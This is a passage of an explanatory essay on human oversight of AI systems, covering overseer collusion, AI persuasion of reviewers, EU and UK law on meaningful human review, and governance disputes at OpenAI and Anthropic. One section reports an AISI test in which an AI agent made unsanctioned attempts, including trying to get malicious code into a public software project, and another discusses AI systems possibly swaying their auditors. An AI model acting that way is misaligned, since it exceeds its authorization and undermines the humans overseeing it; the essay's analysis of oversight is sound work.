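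Most of the hidden rewards that sway an overseer probably aren't money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly took their employees' side. Senior managers struggled to get reliable information from the foremen. A reviewer who works beside an AI team every day may also take its side and soften her reports, even if no one offers her anything.

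A threat can cost an opponent less than a bribe, because the opponent spends almost nothing if the overseer gives in. Threats also work on honest people. The reward for reporting would have to outweigh what the overseer fears, and no salary is enough if she fears for her family. She needs protection, or a role in which outsiders don't know which reviewer handled the case.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport what she found from paying her beforehand to stop looking. The second arrangement is harder to prove because she never writes a false report. Her superiors see only that she finds little misconduct. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* shows why they can infer little from the number she finds when they can observe neither her effort nor the true amount of misconduct. Out of 1,000 claims, she can expect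 to find 10 false ones whether 20 are false and she checks half of all the claims, or 100 are false and she checks a tenth.

The best field evidence on compromised overseers comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines a system in which factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

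For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Since the reform changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. But the auditors' profession and legal duties stayed the same, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the false reports.

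### Persuading the overseer

An opponent might also persuade the overseer, and AI systems have become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI model or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

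The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped pick the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something neutral did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

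In another of the experiments, people could donate some of a £1 bonus after the conversation. The AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had heard was wrong.

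Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but they did not test it. Their participants were online volunteers giving opinions on policy, with no duty to find the truth and nothing to lose by changing their minds. A trained reviewer has a standard to apply and can look at the file. A 13-point shift on an opinion scale also can't be converted into a number of wrong approvals.

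Expertise may offer some protection, but the difference was small. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The debaters' experience suggests that being good at argument doesn't let a person match the AI, but it is weak evidence of how easily debaters would themselves be persuaded.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is an important limit for political campaigns but matters much less for oversight, because an approval takes effect at once, and a reviewer who changes her mind months later can't recall a payment or a missile.

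If volume is the cause, an office can limit it. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to verify each claim that a system makes in defence of its own output. Thirty-seven claims would take her 74 minutes, and she would probably skim them. If the system could submit only its three most important claims, each with a link to the evidence, she would need six minutes. This is consistent with fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, in which raters did best when they saw the evidence without the AI's verdict.

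### AI systems as opponents

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried, without authorization, to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused to approve it. The attempt was the most serious of 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

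AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unclear how far the agent treated the situation as real. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The maintainer was in a much stronger position than most of the reviewers in the earlier cases. Maintainers of public software can normally refuse a contribution without asking a manager, and if they do nothing, the software stays as it is. In inspection game terms, refusing had little downside, while a mistake would have had serious consequences. This probably helped, although one refusal can't show how often maintainers would refuse.

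AISI's own staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test, so that detection depends less on someone outside the institute noticing them.

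## What does the law require of an overseer's authority?

The maintainer who rejected the AI agent's code didn't need anyone's permission, but most overseers have only the authority their employer gives them. Several laws now require employers to grant that authority. How much these laws help depends on who must grant it, who checks that overseers have it, and what protects them when they use it.

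### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules cover high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants and software that public bodies use to grant, stop or reclaim benefits. The caseworker's fraud-flagging software would probably count. The Act splits responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 concerns the system's design, so it falls mainly on the provider. Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. A reject button that only writes to a log would break this rule. But the provider controls only the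 design, so it has still complied if a local manager forbids the caseworker to press the button, as some managers in the Polish job centres did.

The article is weaker on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. It requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of this tendency. Awareness may not be enough, since the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was faulty.

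The deployer must grant overseers their authority. Article 26(2) of the Act requires it to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this sentence (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

Those words cover much of what the Polish counsellors lacked. A manager who forbids overrides takes away the overseer's authority, and one who allows 86 seconds per fraud flag arguably fails to support her. However, the Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case, and its next paragraph preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The courts will have to decide the limits of that freedom.

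Article 26(5) deals with faults that a single reviewer can't fix. If a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The caseworker can't suspend the system herself, but a written warning from her could give her employer that reason, and make it harder for the employer to claim later that it didn't know about the risk. Government lawyers had warned about the method used in Australia's Robodebt scheme before the scheme began, so such a rule might have ended it sooner if its software had counted as AI.

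Nobody has to inspect an overseer's authority before a deployer starts using the system. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and deployers don't need approval for the way they organise oversight. National authorities can investigate afterwards and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, so the benefits office might not face a fine.

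Companies preparing for Article 26(2) often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A chart can show who has formal authority, but not whether their manager discourages them from using it. An inspector would learn more by having a reviewer reject a flag and seeing what happens.

### Two people for a face match

The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

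Suppose that each checker, working alone, wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If the two make their mistakes independently, both confirm a false match in

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of cases. If the second checker knows the first one's answer and simply trusts it, the figure stays at 20%. The word "separately" therefore matters more than the number of people. Two checkers who look at the same blurred image may also make the same mistake, even in separate rooms.

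The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers a second check disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, and agencies have the most use for the technology. A government that wants faster identification can therefore remove the second checker by passing a law.

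### When the rules apply

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the regulation's date of entry into force as 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

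The delay came partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

Older systems get even longer to comply. According to the compliance company Modulos, a high-risk system already on the market before the new dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. If the benefits office already uses its software and leaves it unchanged, the caseworker may have to wait until that date for a legal right to the "necessary authority".

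### A decision "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

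Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. If a human makes the final decision, the article no longer applies, and the affected person loses the rights that go with it. An organisation therefore gains most from a review that looks real but takes almost no effort. European regulators anticipated this. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that their guidelines require more than a symbolic gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

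The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would owe people no explanation and the lender would be unable to give one.

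The question is then how much the score influenced the outcome, rather than whether a human was present. A bank employee's signature on each refusal doesn't help the bank or the agency if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal, as the German court that referred the case had found. The EDPS applies similar reasoning in its cautious default for systems that operators rely on heavily.

The Court of Justice didn't say how strong the influence has to be. A judge can't settle that from the rate of agreement alone, for the same reason that a low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping.

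### The Uber rulings

The most detailed legal test of a nominal review comes from Amsterdam, in a case where Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software detected the suspicious activity, but Uber said a specialised team in Krakow then investigated each case by hand, and two employees had to agree before closing an account. In 2021 a district court accepted this description as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

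In April 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the drivers. Uber had not shown that the reviews were much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures showing that the Krakow team had contacted drivers after a first block and then decided their cases on the basis of a conversation. Uber's written procedure, which required two reviewers to agree, did not make up for the missing evidence.

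Uber had to show that the review was real. The drivers did not have to prove that the reviewers lacked authority, and could hardly have done so because the evidence was inside the company. An employer in Uber's position therefore now has a reason to record what reviewers looked at and how often they reached a different result.

The fourth driver lost his case. Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview is useful evidence that somebody listened, but it doesn't show that the interviewer had the power to keep the account open, which the regulators' guidelines treat as essential.

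The judgment also limited the right to an explanation of the algorithm to fully automated decisions, which excludes people whose cases get a real human review. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a human decides, and that the people affected also need to know how it works. Without an explanation, a driver who wins a proper review might have to contest a fraud score he doesn't understand.

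In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to follow the ruling, according to Eurofound (2023).

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for other driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The board says Uber has stopped the violations.

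Uber has appealed, so the decision isn't final. Hennis (2026) reports in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the company considers the amount disproportionate and says people are involved in these decisions today.

The fine does little to clarify how much review is enough, because the authority based it on a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. The Amsterdam court, by contrast, had to judge a review that existed at least on paper. The fine does make having no review more expensive, since the same money would pay 1,000 reviewers €50,000 each a year for more than 16 years. But it came about four years after the last of the incidents, and a company that doesn't expect to be caught will give it much less weight.

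Further litigation may clarify the rule. A 2026 collective claim published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, is also based on Article 22 and on the argument that drivers don't know how Uber's use of their data affects their pay and the rides they receive.

Article 22 gives rights to the person affected by a decision but none to the reviewer. If a member of the Krakow team had lost her job for clearing too many drivers, the article would not have helped her. It might have helped the drivers, because her dismissal would suggest that the reviewers had little real authority.

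### Britain's new test

British law used to contain the same Article 22. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive rule. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may make most such decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

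The word "meaningful" in the statute makes it harder to pass off a signature as a decision. When organisations judge whether involvement is meaningful, they must consider how far a decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define the word further, although ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't qualify. The data protection regulator and the courts check compliance, mostly after someone complains.

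The change also weakens one reason for staging a sham review, since full automation is now usually legal. But some of the incentive remains, because a company that claims meaningful human involvement can still avoid the safeguards. The right to human intervention may help only after the decision is made. The cleaner in the benefits office could ask for a person to look at his file, but his payments might already have stopped.

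Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks British law leaves people badly protected. According to Crick (2026) in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee said in its September 2026 report that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

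That is a demanding standard, and nobody knows how to guarantee it. Cognitive forcing didn't help the physicians with the failing AI, so even having reviewers form their own view first may not protect anyone. An employer can at least check that a reviewer has evidence besides the score. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government who was writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs "genuine permission and practical power" to act in the time available. Without these, an independent reviewer could reach the right conclusion and still be unable to stop the wrong decision.

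In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also finds that technology companies have far too much freedom to use contracts to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. These organisations are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. A small council, for example, might be liable for software it can't inspect or change. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, with the council in the place of the driver.

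As the committee argues, whoever has the power to prevent harm should be responsible for it, but that isn't always the developer. The council decides how many files each reviewer gets and whether her manager may punish an override. If the developer had to pay for every wrong decision, the council would have less reason to organise good oversight. The EU's division of duties between provider and deployer is sensible in this respect, provided each can get the information it needs from the other.

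The committee called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, and according to Crick it also wants prior approval for high-risk systems. Prior approval would let someone check a reviewer's authority before anyone loses a payment. The government had two months to respond, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

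### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The US government says "appropriate" is a flexible term and the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

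This flexibility is reasonable for a ship under missile attack, but it lets the department largely decide for itself what the standard demands. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Some defensive systems that a person supervises are exempt from review when they protect bases or crewed vehicles from fast or massed attacks. The Patriot shootdowns show that such systems can still kill friendly crews.

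The directive concerns weapons, so software that only proposes targets for people to approve seems to fall largely outside the senior review. The ordinary rules of targeting would then govern the targets Maven suggested in the war with Iran, even if the people approving them had very little time to judge them.

The directive is also easier to change than a statute because it is departmental policy. The secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, though a law passed in 2023 requires the department to notify congressional committees of changes within 30 days. The House bill of July 2026 would put a requirement for human oversight into law.

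The directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, but it does not protect an operator who holds fire because she distrusts the system. Soldiers may refuse a clearly unlawful order. The decision is harder when the target is doubtful, because an operator who wrongly holds fire may let a missile through.

### Protection for the overseer who objects

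Whistleblower laws come closest to protecting an overseer from her employer. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. If an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered a disadvantage, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons.

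The European Commission has also opened a confidential channel for insiders at AI developers. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, legal protection for people who use it begins only in August 2026, although existing product safety rules may have covered some earlier reports.

But suppose the caseworker rejects forty flags in a month and her manager moves her to a worse job. Although she has done what the law expects of an overseer, she hasn't reported a breach, so the directive probably doesn't protect her. She would have a stronger case if she had first reported that the office was denying reviewers their authority. Even then, she might struggle to argue that this breached the AI Act before Article 26 applies to the office's software.

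An employee who reports that her reviews are a sham and that the software makes the decisions may be better off relying on the GDPR. The directive also covers breaches of data protection law, so she could claim protection today.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a much narrower group. It covers employees of companies that train the most powerful AI models, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for telling the authorities or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel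 and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

SB 53 could matter a great deal to someone overseeing a dangerous model that her managers want to release, but it gives her no power to stop the release. It also does not help an overseer at an organisation that only uses AI, such as a care coordinator at naviHealth who thinks a patient needs two more weeks in a nursing facility.

### Too weak or too heavy?

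Critics who find these duties too weak can point to the lack of inspections, the exemptions for police and border agencies, and the lack of protection for overseers who override a system. Ben Green goes further, arguing that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems.

By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems. She calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time. The missing standards support part of her criticism, since a company can't easily budget for "effective" oversight without knowing what an inspector will accept.

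Real oversight is also expensive. The benefits office needed 18 more reviewers to check its flags properly, and at €50,000 each they would cost €900,000 a year. The office might decide to give up the software, which would be a loss if it catches a lot of real fraud and makes few mistakes. But if the office can afford the software only because nobody reviews its flags properly, some of the savings come at the expense of people like the cleaner.

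The two complaints are compatible, because a law can require a lot of documentation while giving the overseer very little power. An office could spend months on risk assessments, training certificates and an organisational chart, and still move a caseworker to a worse job for rejecting too many flags. Forbidding employers to penalise honest, reasoned overrides would require far less paperwork and would address the fear that kept Polish counsellors from correcting profiles. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR explicitly contains such a rule. Employers would still need to be able to discipline a reviewer who overrides out of prejudice, so someone outside her chain of command would have to judge disputed cases.

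## Who can overrule the organisation that runs the system?

Anyone who judges disputed overrides also needs authority, which somebody has to grant. The caseworker in the benefits office can reject a flag because her manager lets her. The manager answers to the head of the office, who answers to a minister, and the minister can replace the software or rewrite the rules on fraud. The supplier's contract may limit what the office can do with the software. A court may be able to overrule all of them.

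Someone higher up can reverse a decision to stop a system, but can also step in where the people below have failed. Robodebt's averaging method continued despite years of internal objections and ended during a court challenge.

Directors, trustees and cabinet members have formal authority, staff and lawyers, so they should have far more real authority than a caseworker. Recent disputes at the companies that build the most capable AI models show some of the limits of that authority.

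### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term. Anthropic wanted assurances on the two prohibited uses and refused on 26 February.

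MeriTalk reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. That label comes from laws that let the government keep out products an outsider could use for sabotage or spying. Three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one on 26 March, but the appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). In August the California court found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government replied that this ruling did not remove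 the other designation because the two were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Morse's main evidence is that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

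One reason to let a supplier refuse is that the company that trained a model has probably studied its failures more closely than the buyer has, and may have good reason to think it too unreliable to choose whom to kill. Its refusal can also cover gaps in the rules, such as those in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where there is no evidence of hostility or bad motive. If a supplier expects to be punished for refusing, it has a formal right to refuse but can't freely use it.

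The government's first argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut a budget, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier could add its own conditions, the armed forces would have to follow different private rules from each one. The government also argues, on practical grounds, that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, which Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, considers the central point. A commander who discovered in the middle of a battle that the software would not perform a task might lose soldiers because of a decision the supplier had made months earlier.

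The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a government can refuse to buy a product with conditions attached and a company can refuse to sell it without them. The harder question is whether the government may also penalise the company. The government's own reasoning partly justifies excluding Claude from contractors' work on Pentagon systems, since a contractor's dependence on Claude could cause the same problems as the Pentagon's. That reasoning is much harder to apply to an order to every federal agency, including those that run parks and pensions.

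"Any lawful use" gives elected officials control over a decision only to the extent that the law addresses the use in question. Where it doesn't, the choice passes from an unelected executive to an appointed secretary, and much of the resulting activity will be secret. A statute on autonomous weapons and surveillance would address both sides' concerns better than a contract or a directive.

The lawsuit also exposed a problem for any supplier that wants to enforce limits on a customer, because the customer sees the power needed to enforce them as dangerous. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk. Yet without some ability to change or withdraw the model, a supplier can do little more than sue when a customer breaks the terms.

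Anthropic's limits were narrow in any case. On 28 February, two days after the refusal, US forces were reportedly using Claude inside the Maven system in the war with Iran. People still approved the strikes, so this use did not obviously count as autonomous warfare. The Pentagon can also turn to other AI companies for the uses Anthropic rules out, so a supplier's refusal prevents a use only if its competitors refuse too or their models can't do the job.

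The refusal did not ruin the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), by 21 November the company had sold shares to the public and expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. A small firm that earned most of its money from the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice.

### OpenAI's five days without Altman

Inside a company, the board of directors can normally overrule the chief executive. In November 2023, a non-profit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 17 November, four of the board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

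OpenAI's directors had every right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

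Like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, OpenAI's directors had a right that would have done too much damage if they used it. They could dismiss Sam Altman, but they couldn't make 700 employees stay when a well-funded rival had offered them jobs. Without those employees, the directors would have had little left to govern.

The directors still had some power, though. One of the four stayed on the board, and Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024, after a law firm had investigated the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. On this account, the board was trying to replace a manager it no longer trusted, although people often cite the episode as a failed attempt to stop dangerous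 AI.

The board may also have lacked the information it needed to intervene. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, it could not have stopped the release, whatever its powers.

In a restructuring completed in October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. A safety committee at the foundation can require the company to hold back a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated these conditions, so there is now government oversight above the board.

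On paper, this gives overseers a more precise power than they had in 2023, since the committee can halt one model without dismissing anybody. Staff are less likely to walk out over a delayed release than over the loss of their leader. But when the arrangement took effect, the foundation and the company had almost the same directors, so overruling the company would largely have meant overruling themselves. The conditions may not last either. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify them if its structure hindered a stock-market listing.

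### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has a different structure, which it set out when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that determine who sits on the board.

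A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a class of shares with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, so the founders win if they agree, however many shares the public buys. If most of them can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). This voting power ends once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days.

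The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who own no stake in Anthropic, holds a share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to Zinner, four board seats are currently assigned to the trust and three to the general vote, which the founders control. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

| Who | Whom they can choose | What they could do about a dangerous release |
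|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders | Nobody, if the founders agree | Complain or sell their shares |
| Founders' company | Three of seven directors | Press the board to act |
| Trust | Four of seven directors | Advise the board or replace its own four directors |
| Board | The chief executive | Order a halt by majority vote |
| Chief executive | Other managers | Order a halt at once |

Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees can't forbid the release themselves, because the filing denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They would have to persuade the four directors they chose, and if the other three opposed a halt, all four would have to vote for it. If one refused, the trustees could replace that director and try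 again, but this could take weeks, and the model might be released before then.

The trust can lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post about the charter in force before the share sale, noted in early October that the trust had not filled one of its four seats. That left three directors on each side. In a tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The chief executive, whom the trust was supposed to check, could therefore have decided a tied vote on whether to release a model.

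The same charter required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This partly solves the problem Toner described, although a transfer is only one of the ways a model can do harm. Outsiders could not judge the trust's full powers because its founding agreement was secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported four days before the filing that the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

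The trust's designers let a large majority of shareholders change its terms without the trustees' consent, and planned for the required majority to grow as the technology became more powerful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains their reasoning. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the new rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders have a special class of shares with votes on a few matters.

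A way to bypass the trustees is sensible, since they can be wrong and nobody else can vote them out. But it means the trust fails as a check in the situation OpenAI's directors faced, where the leaders and almost all the staff were on the same side. The trust is probably strongest when people within the company are divided.

Anthropic's founders have some influence over the checks on them. The trust's control of the board exempts the company from some stock-exchange rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating committee. That committee receives advance notice of new trustees. This gives a founder time to object before the trustees make an appointment, though the notice doesn't include a right to veto it.

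Shareholders who want faster profits have very little power under this arrangement, which may be its main strength. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. They have other forms of influence. Google supplies computing capacity and has offered further financing. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence a decision about safety.

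The trust has not yet publicly overruled the founders. Like the rare overrides in the Polish job centres, this proves little on its own. The trust may have a good relationship with the founders, or it may be too weak to try.

### Stopping while rivals continue

Even a board with undisputed control must consider what competitors will do if it halts development. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful ones may take the lead.

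A simple calculation shows why a company might hold this view sincerely. Let *D* be how bad a disaster would be by the company's own reckoning, *a* how much the probability of disaster falls if the company stops alone, and *C* what stopping costs it. It gains by stopping alone only if

*a* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose *D* is 1,000 points, stopping alone lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, and the company loses 10 points as customers move to its rivals. Stopping would gain it 2 points but lose it 10, so it carries on. If all the leading companies stop together, the risk falls by 3 percentage points, which is worth 30 points, and each company loses only 4 because nobody takes its customers. Each would therefore prefer a joint pause to none, but would refuse to stop first.

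The argument also suits the company, which estimates *a* and *C* itself and profits if *a* is low and *C* is high. Every developer can use the same reasoning, including the one furthest ahead. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, accusing Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing lends the accusation some support, since he describes self-improving AI as the core of its business plan.

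The value of *a* depends on where the danger comes from. If a company discovers that its new model helps users to make weapons and that no rival's model does, holding it back removes almost all of that risk, even though competition makes doing so expensive. By this calculation, carrying on is better only where rivals would soon create the same danger anyway.

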